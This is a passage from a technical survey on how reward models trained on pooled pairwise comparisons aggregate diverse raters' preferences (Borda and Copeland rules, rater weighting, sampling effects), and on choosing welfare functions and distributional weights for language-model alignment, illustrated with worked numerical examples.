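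The proof doesn't assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they don't, the fitted model gets individual pairs wrong but still reproduces each response's average win rate. The proof does assume that the loss has a minimum. A response that never loses would get an infinite score, so Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a small penalty on large scores. The penalty adds a term that also rises with *r*(*y*), so the order doesn't change. The proof also assumes that the responses in each pair are drawn independently. If a developer mostly compares strong responses with other strong ones, the fit matches each response's win rate against the responses it was compared with, and the order can differ from Borda's. In a real reward model, one network produces all the scores, so they can't vary independently. A later section shows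 that such a model can rank a response below one that every rater likes less.

According to *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026), Ernst Zermelo fitted the same model to the 1924 New York chess tournament and published the analysis in 1929, long before Bradley and Terry. Halpern and colleagues find the equation above in Zermelo's paper. In a tournament where everybody plays everybody equally often, the equation implies that the fitted ratings reproduce the order of the final table, which *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes as a familiar result. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) connected this result to elections. Under the Borda count, a voter gives each candidate one point for every candidate ranked lower,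 so a candidate's total is proportional to its average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the result to reward learning.

They also tested this on synthetic data. The alternatives were numbers *a* between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an alternative below 0.8 at *a*. An alternative at or above 0.8 was worth 2*a* half the time and zero otherwise, depending on a factor hidden from the reward model. The average value is therefore *a* for every alternative, and the alternative with the highest average is 1. But the Borda score rises to 0.9 just below *a* = 0.8 and then drops to 0.45. The learned scores followed the Borda score closely, so the alternatives with the highest average value received middling scores.

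### The running example

Suppose the raters in the running example always pick the response they value more, and the developer samples the four responses equally often. The two groups rank the responses in opposite orders, so in every pair the response that group A prefers wins 60% of the time.

| Response | Average utility | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.31 |
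| T | 0.65 | 0.525 | 0.10 |
| U | 0.59 | 0.475 | −0.10 |
| V | 0.44 | 0.425 | −0.31 |

S gets the highest reward, although T has the highest average utility. If the reference model writes all four equally often and λ = 0.1, the trained policy writes S 87% of the time and T 11%. The rewards imply that S beats T 55% of the time and V 65% of the time, but the true figure is 60% for both.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a formula that relates the Borda score to raters' utilities. When raters always pick the response they value more, the Borda score is an average over raters, like average utility, but it first converts each rater's utilities to percentile ranks among the compared responses. Group A's utilities of 1.00, 0.95, 0.75 and 0.40 become 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. Group B's ranks are the same numbers in reverse, so S scores 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.575. Moving from S to T lowers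 group A's utility by 0.05 and raises group B's by 0.20, but both changes become one step in rank, worth 0.25, so the Borda score favors S because group A has more members.

An economist might ask which distributional weights would justify choosing S. Let a member of group B count *w* times as much as a member of group A. In the weighted sum, S beats T only if group A's loss from moving to T exceeds group B's gain:

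0.6 × 0.05 > *w* × 0.4 × 0.20

This requires *w* to be below 0.375. (S must also beat U and V, which it does for any *w* below 1.07.) S is therefore the best response under a weighted sum only if a member of group B counts for less than three-eighths as much as a member of group A. The developer never chose such a weight, and the fit doesn't apply one consistently. If group B valued T at 0.30 instead of 0.20, the comparisons would be identical and S would still win, but *w* would have to be below 0.25 to justify that result.

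### Majority labels

Many developers ask several raters about each pair and train only on the majority's pick. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns the pooled fit into Copeland's rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats in a majority vote. This follows from the theorem above because every win rate becomes 0 or 1, so a response's average win rate becomes the share of other responses it beats.

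*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options that shows how much the labels can matter.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Across its two contests, C gets 25 votes, compared with 24 for B and 20 for A, so a pooled model fitted to all the votes ranks C first. With majority labels, a lead of one vote counts as much as a lead of seven. Each option then has one win and one loss, so all three get the same reward. Conitzer and colleagues use the example to show that the choice of voting rule matters. Among other well-known rules, instant runoff puts A first and ranked pairs puts B first.

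In the running example, majority labels leave the order unchanged but widen the gaps in reward. S wins every comparison instead of 60% of them, so only the penalty on large scores (or stopping training early) keeps its reward finite. The policy then moves further towards S than the raters' split warrants.

### How much each rater counts

Real raters hesitate, and this changes the rule. With choice sharpness η, rater *i* contributes

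Σ *D*(*z*) · σ(η · (*u*ᵢ(*y*) − *u*ᵢ(*z*)))

to the Borda score of *y*. If η is small, the logistic curve is almost straight over the range of utilities, and the fit ranks responses by average utility. As η grows, the curve steepens until each rater's contribution is the percentile rank. In the running example, T comes first until η reaches about 32, when members of group A pick S over T 83% of the time. Above that, S comes first. Judged by average utility, careful raters can thus produce a worse result than hesitant ones, because how often raters hesitate is the only evidence in the comparisons of how much they care.

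Hesitation is not always enough. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider two types of rater who compare an option with a fallback worth zero to everyone. Suppose that 70% of raters value the option at +1 and 30% at −4, with η = 1. The average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the fallback is better. But the share of comparisons that the option wins is

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−4) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517

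and its fitted reward is log(0.517/0.483), or about +0.07. If the 30% valued the option at −400, the average would fall to −119.3 and the option would still win 51.2% of comparisons. Raters who already reject an option 98% of the time have almost no way to register a stronger objection. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are American grants for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention them less, at a small benefit to most users and a large cost to the few who need the money.

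Aouad and colleagues also derive a formula for each rater's influence. Suppose that every response has a list of numerical features and that rater *i*'s utility is a weighted sum of them, with weights θᵢ. Let *X* be the difference in features between the two responses in a pair. The rater's utility gap is then θᵢ · *X*, with η absorbed into θᵢ. If *X* follows a normal distribution centred on zero, the pooled fit is

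θ̂ ∝ E[*w*ᵢθᵢ], with *w*ᵢ = E[σ(θᵢ · *X*) · (1 − σ(θᵢ · *X*))]

The first average is over raters and the second is over pairs. A choice made with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.02 for someone who picks the same response 98% of the time. Each rater's weight is therefore the average variance of their choices, so raters with firmer preferences get less weight.

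The proof starts at the minimum of the loss, where the average of σ(θ̂ · *X*)*X* equals the average of σ(θᵢ · *X*)*X* over raters and pairs. If *X* is normal, Stein's lemma implies that each average equals the covariance matrix of *X*, times a weight vector (θ̂ or θᵢ), times the average slope of σ. The covariance matrix cancels from both sides, and the slope of σ at any point is *p*(1 − *p*).

| Standard deviation of the rater's utility gaps | Weight *w*ᵢ | Pull on the fit (weight × standard deviation) |
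|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 |

As a rater's preferences get stronger, the rater's weight shrinks, but it multiplies a vector that grows at the same rate, so the rater's pull on the fit levels off at about 0.40. A rater whose preferences are ten times as strong as another's has 1.9 times the pull. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that, in the limit, the raters who care most have no effect on the fit.

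Whether this is a fault depends on why a rater's gaps are large. Because θᵢ includes η, a rater with large gaps may care a great deal or may just read carefully. If the gaps reflect careful reading, weighting raters by the full size of their gaps would give careful readers more say than their stake deserves, and the cap partly corrects this. If the gaps reflect how much raters care, the cap is a bias against those with the most to lose. Aouad and colleagues take the differences to reflect how much raters care and propose a different loss, the sign estimator, which a later section discusses.

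Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled fit ranks by average utility, whatever the sharpness, if raters' deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. The proof excludes some unusual distributions. Random slips of judgement may well meet these conditions, but groups with settled tastes don't, because someone who likes S more than average will probably like T more than average too.

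Raters can also disagree because they were given different instructions. In a dataset that Anthropic published, raters judged half of the pairs by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and another on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, the model trained on helpfulness for 52.4%, and the pooled model for 25.1%. The relative sizes of the two halves helped determine how the pooled model weighted safety against helpfulness. The test covered only the reward models' scores, not chatbots trained with them.

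### The choice of responses to compare

The Borda score compares a response with the alternatives in the sample, so the pooled fit depends on which alternatives the developer draws. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two groups of equal size and η = 1.

| Response | Utility to group 1 | Utility to group 2 | Average |
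|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

The second response narrowly beats the first, in 50.2% of comparisons, but the first beats the third 57.5% of the time, while the second does so only 52.0% of the time. The first response's advantage against the third counts for more when the third appears more often. Shirali and colleagues draw the first two responses equally often and raise the third's share of the sample from 2% to 4%. The second response ranks above the first at 2% and below it at 4%. The ranking also depends on η, the sharpness of choice. When all three responses are equally common, the first ranks highest, but halving η puts the second above it. Both reversals happen without any change in people's utilities, and more data would not prevent them, because these are the results with unlimited comparisons.

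Shirali and colleagues built a less artificial example from a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. When the four answers were sampled equally, the Borda score ranked the third answer highest, although it was the second or third choice of each group. The fourth answer, "not at all likely", had the highest average utility. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others changed the Borda winner. The utilities come from a model of how people answer surveys, not from ratings, so the example shows that real opinions can have this structure, but not how often they do.

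Minimax regret has a similar problem, as the section on treatment choice described, because adding an option that the planner rejects can change the choice between two others. Average outcomes in a randomised trial avoid this problem because economists correct for the assignment probabilities. A developer could do the same by recording how likely each response was to come up and reweighting the comparisons to match a fixed reference distribution. That would stop the ranking from changing with every new batch of samples, but someone would have to choose the distribution, and very rare responses would get huge weights. Without such a correction, the alternatives are usually whatever an earlier version of the model tended to write. If it wrote many near-copies of one answer, each counts as a separate opponent, which a later section discusses.

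### The case for Borda

None of this makes Borda a bad rule. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those with deep but narrow support. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a third of readers strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1.00 for medium, but medium has the highest Borda score. They call this "mediocrity promotion". Yet every reader gets a utility of 1 from a medium summary, while two-thirds get nothing from a long one, so a developer might reasonably prefer medium. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who mostly stress Borda's drawbacks, also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

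The economist Eric Maskin has made a more formal case. Suppose that 45% of voters rank three options J, L, K and the other 55% rank them K, J, L. A majority prefers K to each of the others, but J has the higher Borda score, 72.5% to 55% (leaving out ties of an option with itself). *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among Borda's known failures, since the rule can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head. In *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule*, Maskin (2022) uses the position of L to judge how strongly voters prefer J or K. The 45% place L between the two, which suggests that they see a large difference, while the 55% place J and K next to each other. If each voter's three utilities were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected gap between J and K would be 0.50 with L between them and 0.25 without. Maskin proves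 that Borda is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms, such as treating all voters alike. One of the axioms lets the ranking of two options depend on how many others each voter places between them, but on nothing else about those others.

The argument is about what is likely, so it can fail in a given case. Take the two groups from Shirali and colleagues' example, but let the third response be worth 2 to everyone. Group 1 now ranks it between the other two and group 2 ranks it last, which suggests that group 1 cares more about the choice between the other two. In fact, those two differ in value by 5 for group 1 and by 6 for group 2. With only two responses to compare, the second has the higher Borda score, but adding the third puts the first ahead, 0.62 to 0.55. Maskin also has in mind a fixed list of candidates that every voter ranks, while a developer's list depends on what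 the model happened to write. Philosophers and economists still argue about the Borda count even for ordinary elections. *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* defends majority rule against Donald Saari, one of Borda's strongest advocates.

Voters can also manipulate the rule. In Maskin's example, the 55% could get their favourite, K, by pretending to like J least, which would cut J's score to 45%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have the same incentive to misreport. Paid raters may have little reason to misreport, but users who rate a chatbot's answers to a political question might do so.

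Borda tends to favour compromise, but in the running example S wins even though it is the worst response for 40% of raters. When two groups rank everything in opposite order, the larger group gets its favourite. If group B ranked T second instead of third, T would have a Borda score of 0.625 and beat S. A pooled reward model can therefore rank a compromise first when the groups' rankings partly agree, but it does not protect the minority on questions that split raters into two opposed groups.

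## Choosing the welfare function and the weights

In the running example, the pooled reward model ranked S first, as if a member of group B counted less than three-eighths as much as a member of group A. A developer would be unlikely to announce such a weight. To choose weights on purpose, the developer needs a welfare function. Economists use several, and they can lead to different choices even when everyone agrees on the utilities. We assume for now that the developer knows the utilities and can compare them between people.

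### The main candidates

The simplest welfare function is the plain average of the utilities *u*ᵢ of *n* people:

*W* = (1/*n*) Σ *u*ᵢ

A group-weighted sum takes each group's average utility *ū*_g and multiplies it by the group's share of the population, *s*_g, and by a distributional weight, *w*_g:

*W* = Σ *w*_g · *s*_g · *ū*_g

Suppose each member of group A has weight 1 and each member of group B has weight *w*. In a move from T to U, group A loses 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 and group B gains 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, so U is better than T only if *w* exceeds 2. The same calculation for each step shows that S is best when *w* is below 0.375, T when it is between 0.375 and 2, U when it is between 2 and 3.5, and V when it is above 3.5.

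These weights depend on which group people belong to, not on how well off they are. Anthony Atkinson's welfare functions, from 1970, do the opposite. They apply a concave function to each utility before averaging, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. The usual choice is the isoelastic form:

*W* = (1/*n*) Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−ε) / (1 − ε)

The number ε sets the aversion to inequality. At ε = 0, welfare is the plain average of utilities. As ε grows, welfare depends more on the worst-off person, and in the limit only on that person. The formula is undefined at ε = 1, so the logarithm of *u*ᵢ is used instead. This gives the same ranking as Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities. In the running example, T is best up to ε ≈ 0.6, U from there to about 5.3, and V beyond that.

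A third approach weights people by their rank. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2021), in *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice*, brought such functions into treatment choice. Let *Q*(*t*) be the utility of the person at rank *t*, where 0 is the worst-off person and 1 the best-off. Then

*W* = ∫₀¹ *Q*(*t*) · ω(*t*) d*t*, with ω(*t*) = (*k* − 1)(1 − *t*)^(*k*−2)

The weights ω(*t*) belong to the extended Gini family. Setting *k* = 2 gives the plain average, and *k* = 3 gives the average multiplied by one minus the Gini index, a measure of income inequality. For response U, group B is the bottom 40% of people. With *k* = 3 it receives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 of the total weight, so welfare is 0.64 × 0.35 + 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.494. T is best for *k* below about 2.7, and V is best for *k* above about 5.

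Finally, Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, use the average utility of the worst-off share α of the population:

*W* = (1/α) ∫₀^α *Q*(*t*) d*t*

With α = 1 this is the plain average, and as α shrinks it approaches the utility of the worst-off person.

| Response | Plain average | Nash (geometric mean) | Gini, *k* = 3 | Worst-off 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.360 | 0.00 |
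| T | **0.65** | 0.509 | 0.470 | 0.20 |
| U | 0.59 | **0.553** | **0.494** | 0.35 |
| V | 0.44 | 0.437 | 0.416 | **0.40** |

S comes first in no column, because T has both a higher average and a smaller gap between the groups.

Kitagawa and Tetenov note that, under a rank-dependent welfare function, the best treatment for one subgroup can depend on how the planner treats the others, because everyone's rank depends on everyone's outcome. Similarly, the best response to one prompt can depend on the model's answers to other prompts. Suppose the model's other answers give each member of group B 0.80 more than each member of group A. Group A is then worse off overall whether the response to this prompt is T, U or V, and with *k* = 3 the best response is T instead of U. A developer who applies a Gini function to each prompt separately therefore compensates people for losing on one question even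 if they win on most others. Maximizing the plain average gives the same response whether the developer evaluates prompts separately or together.

### Transfers from the better off to the worse off

Economists often require a welfare function to satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it leaves their ranks unchanged. People cannot transfer utility as they can money, so a developer would use the principle to test how a welfare function compares distributions of utility.

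Atkinson's functions pass for any ε above zero, as do the extended Gini functions with *k* above 2 and Nash welfare when utilities are positive. The plain average doesn't change when one person gains what another loses. A group-weighted sum can fail outright. Under V, group B has 0.50 and group A has 0.40. If *w* is 3.6, taking 0.01 from a member of A and giving it to a member of B raises the sum, although it moves utility from the worse off to the better off.

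The worst-off share passes only in part. Fan and colleagues note that a transfer counts as an improvement only if it crosses the cutoff α, because everyone below the cutoff has the same weight and everyone above it has none. If half of group B got 0.10 from T and the other half got 0.30, the worst-off 40% would still average 0.20. Under U, group A could fall from 0.75 to 0.36 without changing the measure.

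### What each function costs in data

Protecting the worst off usually makes the guarantee on regret weaker. Kitagawa and Tetenov extend empirical welfare maximisation, which picks the rule with the highest estimated welfare in the trial, to rank-dependent functions and prove that

Maximum regret ≤ *C* · ω(0) · (Υ/κ) · √(*v*/*n*)

The constant Υ limits how often outcomes can be very large, and the other symbols are as in the earlier bound. The new factor, ω(0), is the weight on the worst-off person, which equals *k* − 1 for the extended Gini family. It is therefore 1 for the plain average, 2 for *k* = 3 and 5 for *k* = 6. Because the bound on regret falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, keeping the same bound takes four times as many subjects at *k* = 3 as for the plain average, and 25 times as many at *k* = 6.

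For the worst-off share, ω(0) is 1/α. These weights satisfy the theorem's conditions, so targeting the worst-off 40% would require 6.25 times as many subjects. Fan and colleagues prove a separate bound for large samples that also covers observational data. Its constant rises as α shrinks, partly because only a fraction α of the sample carries information about the people who count. Neither bound covers the single worst-off person, whose weight would have to be infinite.

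These multiples are upper bounds and may be far too pessimistic. Kitagawa and Tetenov also prove a lower bound on what any non-randomised rule can achieve, and for *k* = 6 that bound is only about 4% higher than the one for the plain average.

The other functions need no new theory. A planner can apply Atkinson's concave function to each outcome and then maximise the average as before, with a bound that depends on the range of the transformed outcomes. For Nash welfare the transformed outcomes are logarithms, so the range is 4.6 if utilities lie between 0.01 and 1, but it is infinite if they can reach zero, and then there is no guarantee. Group weights multiply the outcomes, so the bound rises at most in proportion to the largest weight. Opocher describes a method by Viviano and Bradic that avoids fixing the weights in advance. The planner finds every rule that is best for some pair of weights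 on two groups, then picks the one that is least unfair by a chosen measure. The resulting unfairness exceeds the lowest achievable by an amount that shrinks with 1/√*n*. In the running example, each of the four responses is best for some weight, and the method selects V if unfairness is measured by the gap between the groups.

Kitagawa and Tetenov returned to the American job-training trial to see how much the welfare function matters in practice, this time with 9,223 applicants and no deduction for costs. The table gives their results for rules that score people by a weighted sum of education and earlier earnings. The Gini columns show the income that, if everyone had it, would be just as good under the Gini welfare function.

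| Function maximised | Share treated | Average earnings | Gini income, *k* = 3 | Gini income, *k* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 96% | $16,670 | $7,528 | $1,820 |
| Gini, *k* = 3 | 78% | $16,489 | $7,537 | $1,839 |
| Gini, *k* = 6 | 51% | $16,154 | $7,405 | $1,852 |

Moving from the plain average to *k* = 6 nearly halves the number of people who get training but raises the *k* = 6 measure by only $32, a difference small enough that it could easily be noise. In the same trial, Fan and colleagues found that rules aimed at the average could cost the bottom quarter a substantial amount, while rules aimed at the bottom 25% or 30% also did reasonably well by the other measures.

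Regret also depends on how the planner writes the welfare function. The geometric mean and the average logarithm rank known outcomes identically but can disagree under uncertainty, as Zambrano (2025) shows with a three-person example in *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment*. Treatment *a* leads to incomes of 4, 6 and 5 with probability 2/3, and to 2 for everyone otherwise. Treatment *b* leads to incomes of 3, 8 and 10 with probability 2/3, and to 1 for everyone otherwise. The expected geometric mean is higher for *b* (4.48 against 3.95), while the expected average logarithm is higher for *a* (1.29 against 1.22), because taking logarithms adds risk aversion on top of inequality aversion. To avoid this added risk aversion, Zambrano recommends stating welfare as the income that would be just as good if everyone received it. The same advice applies to a developer who maximises Nash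 welfare by averaging logarithms, which is convenient in training.

### Comparing utilities between people

Everything so far assumes that a utility of 0.50 means the same for both groups, which we can't check from comparisons. Tripling group B's utilities and dividing its choice sharpness by three would leave the comparisons unchanged but would change the response with the highest average from T to U. In a sum, changing a group's unit of utility has the same effect as changing its weight, so a developer who averages utilities "without weights" still sets weights by choosing the units.

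The choice of welfare function depends on how far a developer can compare different people's utilities. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government* (2024) tabulates the classical results. These results apply to welfare functions that work for any utilities, respect unanimous preferences, treat people alike, and rank any two options using only people's utilities for those two options.

| What is comparable between people | Welfare functions that remain |
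|---|---|
| Nothing | None (Arrow's impossibility theorem) |
| Gains and losses, but not levels | Sum |
| Levels, but not gains and losses | Minimum or maximum |
| Both | Sum, minimum or maximum |
| Both, with a common natural zero | Isoelastic functions, including Nash, as well as all of the above |

The list leaves out the rank-dependent functions, which meet the same conditions if both levels and gains are comparable.

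Tripling group B's utilities doesn't change how Nash welfare ranks the responses, which is attractive when nobody knows the right units. But the ranking does depend on where zero is set. If every utility in the running example rises by 1, the response with the highest Nash welfare changes from U to T. Reward scores have no natural zero, so a developer would have to choose one, such as the utility of a refusal. Some responses might then have negative utilities, and the product of utilities would no longer be a sensible measure of welfare.

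Economists can sometimes use money as the common unit. *Incorporating Social Welfare in Program-Evaluation and Treatment Choice* (2021) shows how to compute weighted average welfare from people's choice probabilities, and applies the method to demand for private tuition in India. Raters don't pay for the responses they choose, so reward learning has to set the scale by convention. The conventions below are common in work on rewards or voting, and each treats group B differently.

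| Convention | Implied weight on a member of B | Best response by average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices are equally noisy | B's sharpness divided by A's | Depends on that ratio |
| Everyone's best response scores 1 and worst scores 0 | 1.20 | T |
| Everyone's scores have the same standard deviation | 1.27 | T |
| Everyone's scores add up to the same total | 2.95 | U |
| Percentile ranks, as in the Borda score | No single weight | S |

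The first convention is built into models that give every rater the same logistic function. A rater's unit of utility is then the gap at which they pick the better response 73% of the time. If group B chooses 2.5 times as sharply only because its members read more carefully, they still count 2.5 times as much, and U wins.

Scaling everyone from 0 to 1 gives each person a similar say, but it also inflates the preferences of people who care little. In the college admissions example from the previous section, it would treat a well-off user's mild dislike of reading about grants as equal to a poor student's need for the money. The scaling also depends on which responses are on the list. Adding one worth −0.10 to group A and 0.25 to group B would widen A's range from 0.60 to 1.10. The implied weight on B would rise to 2.2 and U would win, although the new response is no better than third choice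 for anyone. Every convention involves a judgement about whose preferences are stronger. The developer can at least report the weights that a convention implies and check whether a different convention would change the chosen response.

### Why add utilities up?

The standard argument for a sum is John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If society's preferences over risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) cite the theorem in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* to justify their use of weighted sums.

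Suppose a coin toss gives one of two people a utility of 1 and the other 0.04, while the alternative gives both 0.30 for certain. Each person expects 0.52 from the toss and so prefers it. A planner who maximises the expected geometric mean values the toss at only 0.20 and the certain option at 0.30, and so imposes the certain option on both. The planner could respect their wishes by taking the geometric mean of their *expected* utilities, which is 0.52. But this values the toss at 0.52 and each of its outcomes at 0.20, which breaks the expected-utility axioms. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that there is nothing wrong with this, because the toss gives both people a fair chance.

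*What is the general Welfare* (Manski 2025) calls these two standards equal treatment ex ante, when people face the same chances, and equal treatment ex post, when they get the same result. The distinction matters less for a model that answers the same person thousands of times, because luck averages out. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that a planner with an equality-minded rank-dependent welfare function never gains by randomising when each person gets one treatment. But if people care about their average over many answers, randomising can help. A policy that writes U 20% of the time and V the other 80% gives both groups an average of 0.47, while the worst-off 40% get at most 0.40 from any single response.

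Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. The usual further argument for equal weights is that an impartial person would imagine having the same chance of being anyone, which again requires comparable utilities.

Another objection is that utilities are not the only thing that matters. Amartya Sen called judging outcomes by personal welfare alone "welfarism" and considered it very restrictive. Manski finds this objection puzzling because people's utilities can include a desire for justice or equality as well as for their own comfort. A rater might accept a duller answer so that other users get a fairer one. But utilities defined this broadly also include desires that a developer may not want to serve, such as a rater's pleasure in an insult aimed at other people. Manski quotes Marc Fleurbaey's explanation that economists usually leave out both altruism and malice so that the allocation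 of resources doesn't depend on how altruistic or malicious people happen to be.

The objection seems stronger for language models than for job training. Readers may prefer a flattering falsehood to an unwelcome truth, and a better estimate of their average utility would not fix this. A developer who thinks accuracy matters in itself could impose it as a constraint and maximise welfare among the accurate responses. Manski reports that public economists have similarly treated horizontal equity, the principle that relevantly identical people should be treated identically, as a constraint on which policies are allowed.

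### Explicit welfare in language-model training

In 2022, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that people with opposing views could accept. Participants wrote opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, and rated candidate statements. The researchers trained a reward model to predict each person's rating, then used an explicit welfare function to combine the predictions and rank the candidates. People preferred the model's statements to those of an ordinary prompted model more than 70% of the time. The task suited the method because each statement had a small, known audience whose opinions were part of the model's input, whereas a general chatbot has a large audience whose opinions are mostly unknown.

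Wojtowicz and colleagues approach the problem for a whole deployed model. Like Aouad and colleagues, they assume that person *i*'s utility is a sum of a response's features with weights θᵢ. In deployment the model repeatedly chooses between two responses, which differ in their features by *X*, and picks the first with probability *p*. The model's impact is

ψ = E[*X* · (*p* − ½)]

where the average is over the choices that come up in deployment. It measures how much more of each feature people get than they would if the model tossed a coin. Person *i*'s gain over the coin toss is then θᵢ · ψ, and total welfare with weights *w*ᵢ is

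*W* = (Σ *w*ᵢθᵢ) · ψ

This is useful because welfare is a complicated function of the model's parameters but a linear function of its impact. The achievable impacts also form a convex set, so the developer can use standard linear optimisation methods to find the best impact, then find the parameters that produce it.

Suppose the model can write only T or U, and let *p* be the probability that it writes T. Compared with a coin toss, each member of group A gains 0.20(*p* − ½) and each member of group B loses 0.15(*p* − ½). Total welfare is (0.12 − 0.06*w*)(*p* − ½), so, as before, the model should always write T if *w* is below 2 and always write U if it is above 2. At *p* = 1, each member of group A gains 0.10 and each member of group B loses 0.075. The developer can see these losses and limit them, for instance by requiring that nobody lose more than 0.05. Such limits are also linear. The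 strongest version protects the worst-off person, and a later section compares ways of doing this for groups.

Linearity is less restrictive than it sounds, because the features can be complex. But the framework takes people's utilities as given, in units set by the logistic choice model, so it uses the first convention in the table above. The welfare-maximising model also makes nearly every choice deterministically, which a KL constraint would prevent.

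If people know that the developer averages their utilities, they also have a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues study mechanisms that remove this incentive. One is a separate vote on each choice, which doesn't count how strongly people feel. In the running example, group A would win every vote, and the model would write S. Another is random dictatorship, which uses the preferences of one randomly drawn person. The model would then write S 60% of the time and V 40%, giving group A an average utility of 0.76 and group B 0.20. Writing T would give group B the same utility and group A 0.95. Removing the incentive to exaggerate can therefore lower utility considerably, and for paid raters it may not be worth that loss.

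### Who sets the weights

Economists rarely claim the authority to set distributional weights. Paul Samuelson wrote in 1947 that economists may study the consequences of value judgements whether or not they share them. Manski admits to using "pragmatic" welfare functions, based partly on guesses about society's values and partly on convenience. He adds that tax economists who choose weights to reflect society's concern for fairness seem to imagine an outside party, perhaps a moral philosopher, assigning them. In reward learning, the developer is that outside party. Raters judge responses, but nobody asks them how much other people should count.

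The weights could also depend on circumstances. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients, but in a crisis they try to save the most lives. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, capture this with a function in which the weight on the worst-off person rises with total welfare. In their simplest version, welfare *v* solves

*v* = (1 − *v*) · average + *v* · minimum

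In the running example, this selects U, with 0.476 against 0.448 for T. If every utility were half as large, it would select T, while all the functions in the earlier tables would keep the same rankings. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which hard times call for more concern for the vulnerable, so a developer would still have to decide which pattern fits.

Another option is to infer the welfare function from people's judgements. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, suppose that a decision-maker repeatedly chooses between two policies and that the researcher knows everyone's utility from each. They assume a welfare function from the isoelastic family, written as

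*M* = (Σ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ^*p*)^(1/*p*)

where *p* equals 1 − ε. If the weights *w*ᵢ are known, the number of judgements needed to learn *p* grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, *d*. If the weights are unknown it grows with *d* log *d*. Errors raise the requirement by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the chance that a judgement is wrong: about 1.6 times as many judgements at a 10% error rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

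The choice of questions also matters. If a judge weights people equally, preferring U to T implies that ε is above 0.6. But a judge with no aversion to inequality would also prefer U if they gave members of group B more than double the weight of members of group A. A second question can distinguish the two explanations. It compares V, which gives group A 0.40 and group B 0.50, with a response that gives them 0.30 and 0.60. Anyone who weights people equally prefers V, whatever their aversion to inequality, so a judge who prefers the other response must be giving members of group B more weight.

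The method needs known utilities, and obtaining them is the hard part of reward learning. It also learns the values of one consistent decision-maker. If a developer asked a thousand members of the public, they would disagree about the weights, so someone would have to aggregate their answers. Asking about weights may still be progress, since people who want different responses could agree on how much the minority should count, but whether they would agree needs testing.

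Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues for keeping such choices out of training when a model predicts a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a patient has a disease. Suppose missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A developer can weight missed cases nine times as heavily in the training loss, or train the model to report accurate probabilities and advise doctors to act above 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. With a perfect fit, both methods lead to the same decisions. But developers also penalise complexity during training, which pulls predictions towards the middle, and the weights affect which distinctions the model learns. If patients with a 5% risk and a 20% risk end up with the same score, no later adjustment can separate them. Gans proves that training without preferences and applying them afterwards is at least as good for every decision,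 provided that building them into the loss makes extra information less valuable, but notes that this condition can fail under common ways of scaling the weights. The advantage can also reverse when people find it hard to use probabilities well.

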